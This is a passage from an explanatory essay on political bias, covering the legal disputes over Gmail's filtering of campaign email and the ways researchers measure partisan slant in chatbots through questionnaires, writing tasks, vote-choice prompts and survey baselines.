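The FEC's commissioners judged Google by its intent when they dismissed the complaint against it in 2023, because whether something legally counts as a contribution depends on its purpose. The FEC's own lawyers had recommended dismissal in an earlier report. They were willing to presume that the 2020 audit was sound and that the filter had a "disparate impact" on the two parties, and they noted that Google had not explained "with any specificity" why the audit found such a gap. But they concluded that a gap alone did not show an electoral purpose.

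The commission had applied the same test in earlier cases. In one, a vice president of the wrestling company WWE had asked a newspaper to retract a negative article about Linda McMahon, a Senate candidate who owned the company. The commission found no contribution because WWE was defending its business reputation. It reached the same result when Twitter labelled posts that alleged election fraud and blocked users from sharing certain information, even though this may have helped Joe Biden.

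This is a sensible way to decide what counts as a campaign contribution, but it is a weak test of neutrality. In an earlier opinion that the lawyers cite, the commission said a vendor "need not make its services available to committees representing all political ideologies" if it uses objective business criteria. A company could therefore pass the commission's test while serving one side far more than the other.

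The test also doesn't establish which way of handling campaign mail is fairer. In August 2022 the commission accepted that Google had commercial reasons for a plan to exempt campaigns from its usual spam filter. The lawyers then cited that decision to support their view that the filter itself was commercial. Both conclusions may be right, since a company can have business reasons for filtering campaign mail and for not filtering it.

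### The courts did not reach the question

In its lawsuit over mail from 2022, the RNC compared its own results at different times of the month, not the two parties' results. District judge Daniel Calabretta dismissed the suit in a ruling about the lack of evidence of intent in the RNC's allegations. He called the claims "pure speculation" and saw no facts from which to infer hostility or bad faith, according to *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

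Three appeal judges upheld the dismissal in January 2026 without deciding whether the filter was biased. In the Ninth Circuit's *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026), an unpublished ruling that sets no precedent, they rejected each claim for a different legal reason:

- A common carrier owes duties to those who use its services to carry something, but the RNC said that it did not use Gmail to send its messages.
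- California's Unruh Civil Rights Act bars businesses from discriminating, but the RNC had neither used Gmail nor tried to.
- The RNC wanted an injunction under the state's unfair competition law, but by its own account the problem had stopped in October 2022.
- A claim of negligence needed a special relationship between Google and the RNC, which the judges did not find.
- A claim that Google deliberately interfered with the RNC's business needed some separate wrongful act, and the RNC had shown none.

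The judges came closest to discussing neutrality when they considered negligence. They wrote that imposing a duty of care on Google would risk deterring useful spam filtering, and that this risk outweighed the limited harm the RNC alleged. This is the main argument for judging filters by intent rather than results.

Two of the claims failed because the RNC is a sender, while Gmail's filter is a service to recipients. That reasoning would not automatically apply to a Gmail user who had signed up for the RNC's mail and never saw it, though such a user might still lose. Nobody has yet tested equal error rates in court, and a recipient would be the natural person to do it.

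### The trade commission chairman mixed several standards

Ferguson appeals to at least three standards in a two-page letter. He objected that Gmail blocks Republican messages but not "similar messages" from Democrats, which is a claim about equal treatment of similar senders. He also suggested that Google designed Gmail to have partisan effects, which is a claim about intent. Finally, he wrote that the filters may break the law if they "keep Americans from receiving speech they expect". This standard depends on what recipients expect, so a filter could violate it whatever Google intended and however Gmail treated the other party.

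That last argument would apply equally to Outlook, which in 2020 sent almost all Democratic campaign mail to spam. Ferguson's letter concerned only Gmail.

The legal tests that Ferguson cites do not depend on intent. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A statement is deceptive if it matters to consumers and would probably mislead a reasonable one. So the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could in principle act against an accidental gap that the FEC had to ignore.

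Such a case would be hard to win on unfairness. Google could answer that users can look in their spam folders, and that the filter's protection against fraud outweighs the loss of some campaign mail. Deception might be easier to argue, because Google has publicly promised to treat all senders equally. That promise would be false if investigators found a rule that singled out one party, but not if equal rules produced unequal results.

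Ferguson offered little evidence about results. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) notes that his letter cites a comment in which the Republican Senate and House campaign committees claimed that only 30 percent of the Senate committee's emails reached Gmail users' primary inboxes. The committees gave no source for the number, and they gave no figure for Democrats, which would be needed to show partisan bias. In The Markup's test, only 11 percent of mail from political senders of all kinds reached the primary tab.

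Techdirt's *FTC Chair Ferguson's Ridiculous Crusade* argues that Ferguson misunderstood both the FTC's authority and the First Amendment, which limits what government may do about speech. This objection is strong against any order that Gmail deliver more Republican mail, but weaker against a case about a false promise to consumers, which is the kind the agency routinely brings.

According to Barrabi, Google stopped using SURBL's blocklist on 15 September 2025, 18 days after Ferguson wrote. WinRed credits Republican pressure and says Google committed to the change in a letter to Ferguson. The timing makes it plausible that pressure led to the change. But SURBL had already removed WinRed's domains in August, so the change probably mainly protected WinRed against being listed again.

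The FTC does not seem to have followed up with a public case over Gmail. By August 2026 it was considering suing YouTube, another Google service, for removing users' videos, according to MediaPost's *FTC Mulls Crackdown On YouTube Content Moderation* (2026).

### The 2022 pilot gave campaigns their own rules

Google had meanwhile started to treat campaigns differently from other bulk senders. In its *Advisory Opinion Request* of 1 July 2022, Google asked the FEC to approve a pilot program for candidates' committees, party committees and leadership PACs, the fundraising committees that politicians set up to support other candidates. Mail from participants would at first skip the usual spam filter. According to Android Central's *Gmail starts pilot program to exempt political emails from spam filter*, each recipient would see a notice asking whether to keep getting the sender's mail, which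 would continue unless the recipient opted out.

The pilot ran from 13 September 2022 to 31 January 2023, according to Google's *Gmail Verified Sender Program Pilot technical implementation*. Participants had to authenticate their mail with both SPF and DKIM, and the domain in the DKIM signature had to match the verified sending domain exactly. In *Gmail Political Pilot Program*, Lantz (2022) describes being furious at the first reports of the plan, then pleasantly surprised by the published rules.

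In *Gmail Program for Election Mail* (2022), the email consultancy blog Word to the Wise interpreted the rules as a shift from Gmail's general filter towards personal feedback. On that reading, Google stopped applying the same rules to all senders but still applied the same rules to both parties. It also let recipients decide what they wanted instead of predicting it from other people's complaints.

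In the earlier formula, a full exemption sets both c and f to 0. The filter catches no unwanted mail and sends no wanted mail to spam, so the parties have equal spam rates and equal error rates. This is the only way to satisfy both standards when the parties send different shares of unwanted mail. In the example, recipients would get 900 unwanted emails instead of 90 and would have to stop them one sender at a time. A donor whose address had spread to 50 campaigns would need to opt out 50 times.

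Google told the New York Times that the RNC had not signed up for the pilot. That weakens the RNC's complaint about mail lost from mid-September 2022 on, when it could have applied, but not its complaint about earlier months.

### The 2026 program set conditions on conduct

Google's Verified Sender Program began on 8 September 2026, eight weeks before the midterm elections, and has no announced end date. According to the Help Center notice that Wheeler quotes in *Election Spam Is About To Get Even Worse In Your Inbox*, the program helps verified political committees "reliably deliver policy-compliant and non-abusive messages" to personal Gmail accounts. That wording is consistent with both Horne's description of a route past the usual filter and Cocito's assurance that no such bypass exists. Google has not said how it treats verified senders' mail differently from other mail.

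The conditions are clearer. According to Campaigns & Elections, a sender must have registered with the FEC or a state or local election authority, and must pass identity and background checks by Campaign Verify, a nonprofit. It may use only one verified email address per campaign domain and must stay under the 0.3 percent complaint limit. Spam Resource (2026), an email industry blog, adds that senders must use SPF and DKIM and follow Google's rules for bulk mail, which it takes to require DMARC as well.

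Google's ordinary guidelines for large senders already included authentication and the complaint limit, so the main new requirement is proof of identity. That helps against people impersonating a campaign, but does nothing about a real campaign that emails people who never signed up.

The complaint limit is also a weak test of whether people want the mail, because they can ignore or delete an unwanted email without reporting it. If recipients don't want 60 percent of a campaign's emails but report fewer than 1 in 200 of those, the campaign's complaint rate stays below the 0.3 percent limit.

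The limit could still catch some campaigns after they join. Suppose a campaign sends 100,000 emails, of which 40,000 reach the inbox and draw 100 complaints, a rate of 0.25 percent. Once the campaign is verified, all 100,000 reach the inbox. If the 60,000 new recipients are less interested and 300 of them complain, the rate rises to 0.4 percent, which is over the limit. Republican strategist Amanda Elliott seemed to expect such a test. She told the Times that campaigns might now learn whether their politics or their poor practices had sent their mail to spam.

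### Objections from both parties

Democratic strategist Kenneth Pennington told the Times, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, that Google had created a "VIP lane" and was giving in to a false Republican story about bias. Other Democrats feared that the lane would help "scam PACs", committees that raise money for a cause and spend little of it on campaigns. Registration and identity checks won't keep out scam PACs that are legally registered under their real names. Josh Nelson argued in Campaigns & Elections that campaigns should follow the rules that apply to all bulk senders instead of getting "a special lane".

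Nelson is right that the program does not apply the same rules to everyone. Whether that matters depends on whether political mail deserves special protection. There is a reasonable case that it does, because voters lose more when they miss a candidate's message than when they miss a store's sale. But Google's program protects only registered political committees, so some of the advocacy groups whose falling open rates led to The Markup's test in 2019 would probably not qualify.

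Republicans mostly welcomed the change. Eric Wilson of the Republican-aligned Center for Campaign Innovation said it made email more like postal mail, which a carrier delivers whether or not the recipient wants it. He also said Democrats had gained an advantage from their "email marketing infrastructure". If so, the old filter was responding at least partly to how campaigns sent their mail.

Spam Resource was more cautious. It found the written requirements sound but worried about loopholes and lax enforcement, and wanted to watch the program for perhaps a whole election cycle before judging it.

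### Did the program affect the 2026 midterms?

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the program's effect on the midterms. Before it began, strategists in both parties expected it to matter a great deal, and some Democrats hoped to gain more because their party has generally been better at raising money online. An increase in donations that autumn would not confirm these forecasts, since donations normally rise before an election.

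The Inbox.GOP test that Townhall reported in March 2026 could serve as a baseline from before the program, but comparing it directly with a later test would be misleading because delivery at Gmail was changing for everyone. Alaa reports in *Gmail Inbox Placement Fell 9.4 Points in 2026, Validity Says* that the share of bulk mail reaching Gmail inboxes fell from 90.97 percent in the first quarter to 81.57 percent in the third, according to the email data company Validity. A verified campaign whose inbox rate stayed level over that time would have done much better than the average sender.

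Researchers could allow for this by comparing verified campaigns with similar campaigns that did not join. If the inbox rate rose from 60 to 65 percent for verified campaigns and fell from 60 to 52 percent for the others, the program's apparent effect would be 13 points rather than 5. But campaigns chose whether to join, and those with the cleanest lists may have joined first. Researchers could do better by following campaigns that joined on different dates and checking whether each one's delivery improved when Google accepted it.

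## How do the questions put to a language model shape the bias that is found?

Language models are much easier to test than email filters. Researchers who audited email filters could not make a Republican and a Democrat send the same message, so they compared different messages and argued about whether the differences mattered. With a language model, anyone can repeat the same prompt (the text a user types) a hundred times, then change one word and see how the answers change. If two prompts differ only in the name of a party, the party's name explains any difference in the answers larger than the usual variation between runs.

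Results still conflict because a test like this covers only the prompts the researchers chose, and small details of those prompts can decide the result.

### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

In 2023 Fabio Motoki and two colleagues reported that ChatGPT leaned left. They used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements such as "The freer the market, the freer the people". Each statement has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The researchers asked ChatGPT for its own answers and for the answers an average Democrat and an average Republican would give. Across 100 rounds, ChatGPT's own answers had a correlation of 0.96 with the Democrat's and −0.12 with the Republican's.

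Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, published on AI Snake Oil, that the researchers had not tested ChatGPT. The University of East Anglia had said the system was version 3.5 of ChatGPT, but Narayanan and Kapoor identified it as text-davinci-003, an older model that ChatGPT did not use.

Narayanan and Kapoor then put the 62 statements to ChatGPT themselves. The version running on GPT-4 declined to give an opinion on 52 and answered only 5 directly. The free version, which ran on GPT-3.5, declined 33 and answered 24. When they told each version to pick one of the four options, both answered about 80 percent of the statements directly. Motoki's prompt, which demanded a list in a fixed format with no explanations, got an answer every time. Narayanan and Kapoor guessed that OpenAI had trained its models to obey such formats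 because other programs often read the output.

A more damaging objection came from Colin Fraser, whose findings they added to their post. The prompt asked for the model's own choice, then the Democrat's, then the Republican's. When Fraser put the Republican before the Democrat, the model's own choices mostly agreed with the Republican's. Motoki's team had shuffled the statements between rounds and repeated the test 100 times, which reduces the effect of chance, but neither step corrects for a fixed order of parties.

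The team had also run a control test with politically neutral questions, and the model's answers matched both partisans' about equally well. That test can't rule out Fraser's explanation, because a Democrat and a Republican would give the same answers to a neutral question regardless of order.

So the correlation of 0.96 is poor evidence of a left lean, but the reply did not show that ChatGPT was neutral. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that it might well express liberal views to its users. Their main complaint was that outsiders had no data on what people ask chatbots, and so could not write prompts that revealed much about real use. In a talk that October, they said a general problem in testing these systems is that a result may be "an artifact of your prompt" (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023).

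### Forced choices and reworded questions

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues measured the size of such effects in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024). They found 12 earlier studies that had given language models the Political Compass Test, 10 of which used forced-choice questions, where the model must pick from fixed options. They gave the test to ten models with the randomness set to zero and varied how they asked the questions.

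When the researchers showed the four options without insisting on a choice, three of the four OpenAI models never picked one and the fourth did so once. Even the most compliant model, from the French company Mistral, failed to pick one about a quarter of the time. The researchers read 100 of these failed answers. In 63 the model gave arguments for both sides, and in only 6 it refused to answer. Forcing a choice therefore often replaces a balanced answer with a one-sided one. But in 22 of the 100 the model argued for one side, usually while stating that it had no opinions, so counting every failure to choose as neutral would also be wrong.

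The models also responded differently to pressure to answer. The researchers tried increasingly desperate instructions, ending with a claim that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 mostly complied with all of them, and GPT-4 almost never did. Meta's Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped answering when the threats began. One sentence in the prompt could therefore determine whether a study that discards missing answers includes a model at all.

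Röttger and colleagues then reworded the opening question in ten ways that meant practically the same thing. GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when they asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when they asked for its "view". It contradicted itself in this way on 23 of the 62 statements. Its overall position on the test's economic and social scales moved further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's 2020 chart.

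Yet both models in this experiment, GPT-3.5 and one of Mistral's, stayed in the economically left, socially libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings. As with Gmail, the direction of the lean was the same in every test, but its size varied widely.

In the last experiment, GPT-3.5 and Mistral had to write something, such as a blog post, that took a clear stance on each statement. GPT-3.5 mostly disagreed when writing about 19 statements it had mostly agreed with when choosing from options, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any statement. About two-thirds of the changes that affected the economic scale moved the model to the right.

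I doubt that this shows a political shift. If a model disagrees more readily in an essay than in a questionnaire, its measured position will move to the right whenever most of the statements it rejects only in the essay are left-wing. Researchers could check for this by also giving the model the opposite of each statement. If it rejects both the claim that the rich pay too much tax and the claim that they pay too little, its answers reflect a habit of disagreeing rather than a view on tax.

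*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends forced choice as a consistent way to compare models on a large scale, though it concedes that the format loses much of what a model would say in its own words. It cites David Rozado's finding that models leaned in the same direction on different questionnaires. This is a reasonable argument for using a questionnaire to rank models given identical prompts, but a weaker one for applying the result to ordinary conversations, because the questionnaires that gave similar results mostly share the same artificial format.

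### Writing requests from real users

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) later based its templates on requests people had typed to chatbots. It collected 1.77 million opening prompts from five sets of real conversations and identified 32,100 that concerned political matters, of which 8,700 asked for help with writing. Annotators replaced the subject of each writing request with a blank, keeping the original spelling and slang. This left 3,916 different templates, such as "write a blog about ___".

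The researchers drew 212 issues from the same conversations and worded each in three ways, for example as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". Combining these with the 3,916 templates gives 2,490,576 prompts. They tested eight models current in November 2024 on a subset that used 1,000 of the templates, and collected five answers to each prompt. They then used one of the eight, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, to classify the stance of every answer, including its own.

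Although nobody asked these models for an opinion or made them choose, each one took a single stance in at least half of its answers on at least 70 percent of the neutrally worded issues. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 of the 212 issues, and its usual stance was neutral on 69 of them and for or against on 111.

Taking a side is harmless on some of the 111 issues, since hardly anyone wants a balanced essay on domestic violence. But only 25 of the 212 issues concerned crime or hateful ideologies, so GPT-4o-mini usually took a side on at least 86 others. It tended to write in favour of gender-inclusive language and of cutting carbon emissions, both of which divide Americans, while its texts on the ethics of abortion were nearly always neutral. An auditor who asked about only one issue could therefore have found a strong slant or none, depending on whether that issue was emissions or abortion.

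For 20 of the issues, Röttger and colleagues could compare the models with American voters who had answered a political website's questions. On 17 of them, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. The researchers warn that these 20 issues may not represent US politics as a whole, and the website's volunteers may not be typical of voters.

The user's instructions also mattered a great deal. When the prompt asked for a favourable text, GPT-4o-mini usually wrote one on 167 of the 212 issues, and when it asked for a critical text, the model usually wrote one on 197. A user who asks for one side will therefore mostly get it, sometimes with a few points from the other. The default slant mainly affects people who name a subject without specifying a side.

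Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a similar test before Sweden's election that autumn. Researchers gave six models 77 writing tasks on each of 107 political issues. They collected just over 148,000 texts, or three for each combination of model, task and issue, and compared them with the Swedish parties' positions. Five of the models were usually near the middle. Only Grok, Elon Musk's model, clearly differed from the others, on migration, crime and gender.

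The Swedish test and IssueBench both used realistic writing tasks, but their different results don't contradict each other. In IssueBench, the models overwhelmingly supported legal same-sex marriage, as Democrats do and Republicans on balance do not. The same text would hardly look partisan in Sweden, where the large parties accept same-sex marriage. The Swedish test also used newer models, which may be more balanced.

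### Asking a model how to vote

Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) describes a forced-choice test run shortly before the 2026 midterms by the design studio Convovo, led by Cornell University professor Tapan Parikh. Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in each race and added, "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." Grok 4.7 chose the Republican 92 percent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat 97 percent of the time.

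The headline of International Business Times UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) presents 92% as a share of races, but it is a share of only some of Grok's answers. *AI也有政黨傾向？*, a Taiwanese report by 林 (2026), gives counts that the percentages omit. Convovo asked each model about 479 races three times, which gave 1,437 answers per model.

| Convovo's main test | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
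|---|---|---|
| Chose the Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Chose the Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| Other answers | 13 | 24 |
| Preferred party's share of major-party choices | 97% | 92% |
| Preferred party's share of all answers | 75% | 66% |

The models still leaned in opposite directions whichever way the results are counted. They were not just choosing likely winners, since GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

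But few users of ChatGPT would see such an answer. Convovo sent its questions through the API, the interface developers use to build a model into their own software. When it put the same question to the ChatGPT and Grok apps, both refused to answer. OpenAI objected that the test does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT, and a second audit supports this.

Researchers at Princeton had 160 people in five states with close Senate races send questions from their own ChatGPT accounts in the last days before the vote (Algorithms+Elections Project, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). Participants asked for voting advice, for instance by naming the issue they cared about most, but did not order the model to choose. Only 2 of 576 answers recommended a candidate outright, whereas GPT had named someone in 78 percent of its answers in Convovo's test.

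An answer can be slanted without naming a candidate, and the Princeton researchers found small partisan differences in what the answers emphasised. The API also matters because other companies build products on it, and their customers may never open ChatGPT. Convovo's result is a reason for those companies to be cautious, but it doesn't estimate what ChatGPT tells voters.

Chatbots' reluctance to recommend a party extends beyond the US. *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (Catalan News, 2026) reports a study in which chatbots mostly avoided making a recommendation, though Grok and ChatGPT were the most likely to express a preference.

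### Search, hidden instructions and versions

Convovo's follow-up test suggests that much of Grok's slant came from what it found online. With web search turned off and the candidates' names and parties in the question, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in only 43. Convovo changed both the search and the information about candidates, so this comparison alone can't show which mattered. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) adds that Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases without web access. A model that cannot search might decline because it doesn't know who is running, but that would not explain the refusals when the question listed the names, so search is the more likely cause.

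Bot Mutiny found that, with search on, Grok's results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 percent of answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23 percent. If a model repeats what such sites recommend, an audit measures the search results as well as the model. The same model could then give different advice a week later because a website had changed.

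Other chatbots also cite partisan sources. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes an audit by NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings for news sites. Of 168 election answers from seven chatbots, 48.2 percent cited at least one partisan site that imitates a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. These figures do not show which way the answers leaned.

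A chatbot does not search for every question, so two users can get answers from different material. To test whether election questions triggered a search, Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote more than 200 prompts on the US midterms, in three variations each. OpenAI excluded search from its bias evaluation because separate systems find and select the sources. That makes sense for engineers who want to know which part to fix, but voters see answers shaped by both the model and the search.

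Companies also add their own instructions, often called a system prompt, that users do not see. These can set the model's tone or steer it away from certain topics, and they may differ between the API and the app. Begeek reports that Convovo found extra hidden instructions in some of its Grok requests. When an auditor sends the same question twice, the model may therefore receive two different prompts.

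A model's name does not identify which version an auditor tested. In *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), OpenAI announced a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT, while Codex, its programming tool, kept the July version under the same name. Two audits of "GPT-5.6 Sol" that month could have tested different models.

This makes it hard to say whether Grok has moved to the right. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* describes a study, which its writer co-authored with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, in which Americans judged Grok the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025. The researchers put 30 political questions to 24 models and showed the answers to more than 10,000 people, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. About a year later, Grok chose Republicans in Convovo's test, but that test used a newer version of Grok and a different kind of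 question, and it counted Grok's choices instead of asking people to rate its arguments. The Swedish writing tasks, in which Grok also differed from the other models, make a real change more plausible, but only putting the same questions to both versions would show it.

The language of the prompts also matters. IssueBench used only English, and OpenAI began with US English, though it says early results from other regions look similar. A model learns from different writing in each language, so a result in English may not hold in Spanish or Swedish.

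Researchers need several runs because the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose a model would choose the Democrat in a given race 60 percent of the time. A single run would produce a Republican choice 40 percent of the time, and a majority of three runs would be Republican 35 percent of the time. With 101 runs, that would fall to about 2 percent. Three runs were probably enough for Convovo's overall totals, since both models' choices were so lopsided, but not for individual races in which a model's choices were closely split. More runs would not have shown how the models would answer a differently worded question.

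### OpenAI's 500 prompts

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) aimed to cover both everyday questions and difficult ones. OpenAI chose 100 topics from the US parties' platforms and from cultural disputes such as gender roles and parenting. It wrote five questions on each topic, about 500 in all: one neutral, two with a mild liberal or conservative slant, and two in emotionally charged language from either side. A second language model, called a model grader, then rated each answer from 0 to 1 (most biased) under OpenAI's own definition of bias.

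OpenAI reports that its models stayed nearly objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions and showed moderate bias on charged ones. Two older models, GPT-4o and o3, had worst scores of 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. These scores reflect how serious the bias is, so 0.107 does not mean that 10.7 percent of answers were biased. OpenAI's researchers told Axios that there was still room for improvement (*OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet*, 2025).

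In OpenAI's comparison, charged liberal prompts affected the answers more than charged conservative ones. The two sets of prompts differ in more than their politics, so this result doesn't establish that the models are more easily swayed by pressure from the left. On immigration, the charged liberal question asks why "we" fund "racist border militarization" while children die. The conservative one says that the country is being invaded and asks why the military doesn't make the borders safer. The email researchers also had to compare different messages, but OpenAI could have written matching ones.

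An audit can have a fair reason not to use perfectly matched prompts. Angry liberals and angry conservatives write differently, so a matched pair may sound like nothing a real person would type. Matched prompts are better for testing whether politics causes a difference in a model's responses, while realistic prompts are better for finding out what users encounter. A thorough audit would use both and report the results separately.

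### Why a rate can be 0.005 percent or 10 percent

OpenAI also applied its grader to a representative sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all responses showed signs of political bias. Other tests give figures thousands of times as high. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that, in a study by Forum AI, four chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90 percent of the time.

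Those two figures measure different things, since Forum AI's includes factual errors and poor sources and covers only questions about elections. Even with one definition of bias, the rate depends heavily on which conversations are counted. Suppose 1 percent of chats are political, 5 percent of those involve charged questions, 10 percent of the answers to those questions are slanted, and no other answers are.

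| Invented example, one million chats | Number of chats | Slanted answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chats | 1,000,000 | 50 | 0.005% |
| Political chats | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% |
| Charged political chats | 500 | 50 | 10% |

For the same model, a company that samples its traffic would report 0.005 percent and a researcher who tests only charged prompts would report 10 percent, and both figures would be correct.

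More generally, let p be the share of chats that are political and q the share of those that are charged. Let s_c and s_n be the shares of slanted answers to charged and to other political questions. Then

slanted share of all chats = p × [q × s_c + (1 − q) × s_n]

The example sets s_n to zero. If 2 percent of answers to ordinary political questions were slanted instead, that would add 190 slanted answers and raise the overall rate to 0.024 percent. Ordinary political questions outnumber charged ones by 19 to 1 in this example, so a small slant in answers to them affects the overall rate more than a large slant in answers to the charged prompts that attract attention.

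OpenAI's post does not give the share of traffic that was political, the number of responses sampled, or the score at which an answer counted as biased. The sample size matters because biased responses are so rare. If a sample of 10,000 responses contained none, the true rate could still easily be 0.02 percent. A sample with no biased responses would need to be about 30,000 to put the likely upper limit at 0.01 percent.

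About 1.8 percent of the 1.77 million prompts IssueBench collected were English prompts about political matters. If the share is similar in ChatGPT's traffic, OpenAI's estimate would mean that fewer than about 1 in 180 political answers showed any bias. That is hard to reconcile with IssueBench's finding that an OpenAI model usually took a side on half the issues.

It also fits badly with a Washington Post test from June 2026. *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions* (Vivek, 2026), the Post's article as reprinted by Jewish World Review, reports that the model behind ChatGPT answered nearly every question with only left-leaning arguments, while Google's Gemini mostly gave both sides. The Post used hot-button questions that researchers had designed. If the models in OpenAI's 2025 sample had behaved the same way, the overall rate would have stayed below 0.01 percent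 only if answers to such questions made up no more than about 1 in 10,000 responses.

The choice of total therefore explains much of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. OpenAI's grader must also count fewer answers as biased than the other tests do. For example, a blog post in favour of cutting emissions has a clear stance by IssueBench's measure, but OpenAI's grader might not count it as biased if the user had asked for one side.

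Even a low rate of biased answers across all chats can mean that many people see one. If 0.01 percent of answers were biased and these were spread at random, someone who receives 1,000 answers a year would have about a 10 percent chance of getting at least one. In practice, people who discuss politics every day would get most of them. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites surveys in which between 8 and 40 percent of US adults had used AI for election information, depending on how the question was asked. Political questions presumably also make up a larger share of chats before a vote, so an average from a quiet month could understate the rate of biased answers in an election week.

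The estimate is no easier to check for newer models. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), which the company updated two weeks before the midterms, refers to the 2025 evaluation and gives no scores for GPT-6 models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on its hardest safety prompts are "not representative of average production traffic". Results on charged political prompts are similarly unrepresentative, so an average over all traffic is a poor guide to how ChatGPT answers political questions.

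## Against what standard is a language model's slant measured?

Two auditors can put the same questions to a model, get the same answers and still disagree about whether it leans left, because an answer is only left-leaning compared with something. Email auditors could compare one party's spam rate with the other's. A model asked about taxes gives a single answer, so the auditor has to bring in a baseline from outside the test:

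slant = the model's position − the baseline

Suppose a model recommends a federal minimum wage of $12 an hour, and a higher wage counts as further left.

| Invented baseline | Zero point | Result for the $12 answer |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of a quiz whose options run from $0 to $20 | $10 | Left by $2 |
| Median answer in a national survey | $12 | Neutral |
| Midpoint between the two parties' bills in Congress | $14 | Right by $2 |

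Moving the zero point shifts every model's score by the same amount, so it can change which model looks least biased but not which of two models is further left. If two other models recommended $9 and $15, the $9 model would look the most neutral of the three when measured against the quiz, and the $15 model would look the most neutral when measured against the midpoint in Congress.

### The centre of a quiz

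Researchers like quizzes such as the Political Compass Test partly because they come with a defined centre. But that centre depends on the statements and scoring the quiz's writers chose, and it may not match the middle of any country's politics.

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a 2025 test of seven chatbots on two quizzes, the Political Compass and a 16-question quiz from the Pew Research Center. Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass since an earlier researcher's test, but it came out as an "establishment liberal" on Pew's quiz, which compares people with the American population. Arya, a model that the right-wing platform Gab built to be conservative, scored on the far right of both. Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's Truth Social, scored on the left of both, even though it cited mostly conservative outlets.

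A model that strongly agrees with half the left-wing statements and half the right-wing ones can score in the centre without holding moderate views, and so can one that answers at random. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) found that base models, which have learned to predict text but not to follow instructions, scored close to the centre on three quizzes. Rozado suspected that this was partly because their answers were often incoherent.

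### What the public thinks

National surveys offer a baseline that quiz writers don't control. Shibani Santurkar, Esin Durmus and colleagues made the best-known early use of them in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew's surveys and compared the probability that each of nine models gave to each option with the share of Americans who had picked it. For a question with N options in order, from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support" for example, their score was

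agreement = 1 − W / (N − 1)

W is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose Americans split 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent across four options, while a model puts 10 percent on the third and 90 percent on the fourth. W is 0.9, and the agreement is 1 − 0.9/3, or 0.7.

The models' answers typically differed from the public's about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Those OpenAI had trained on human feedback were closest to the views of liberal, educated and well-off Americans, and one of them approved of Joe Biden more than 99 percent of the time. All nine models are now long out of date, but the method still shows what matching the public would mean. A model could score a perfect 1 only by supporting a policy in some conversations and opposing it in others, in the same proportions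 as Americans do. That would suit a program that simulates survey respondents, but hardly one that people consult for information.

Public opinion also isn't always halfway between the parties. A majority of Americans have supported the death penalty for decades, according to Gallup polls cited in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. An essay giving both sides equal space would therefore be left of the public on that issue, although most people would call it balanced.

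Fabio Motoki's 2023 test compared ChatGPT with its own imitations of a Democrat and a Republican. Motoki et al. (2025) tested whether ChatGPT's values align with those of Americans in general. This is a better baseline than the imitations, which depend on how accurately the model portrays partisans.

### The language of Congress

Rozado wanted a measure that did not force models to choose from fixed options. He collected 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats in Congress use far more than Republicans, such as "gun violence", and 1,000 that Republicans favour, such as "balanced budget". He then had models write thousands of policy recommendations and comments on public figures, and compared how often each phrase appeared:

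score = JSD(model, Democrats) − JSD(model, Republicans)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two sets of frequencies are and is 0 when they are identical. Every chatbot tested had a negative score, which means that its wording was closer to the Democrats'.

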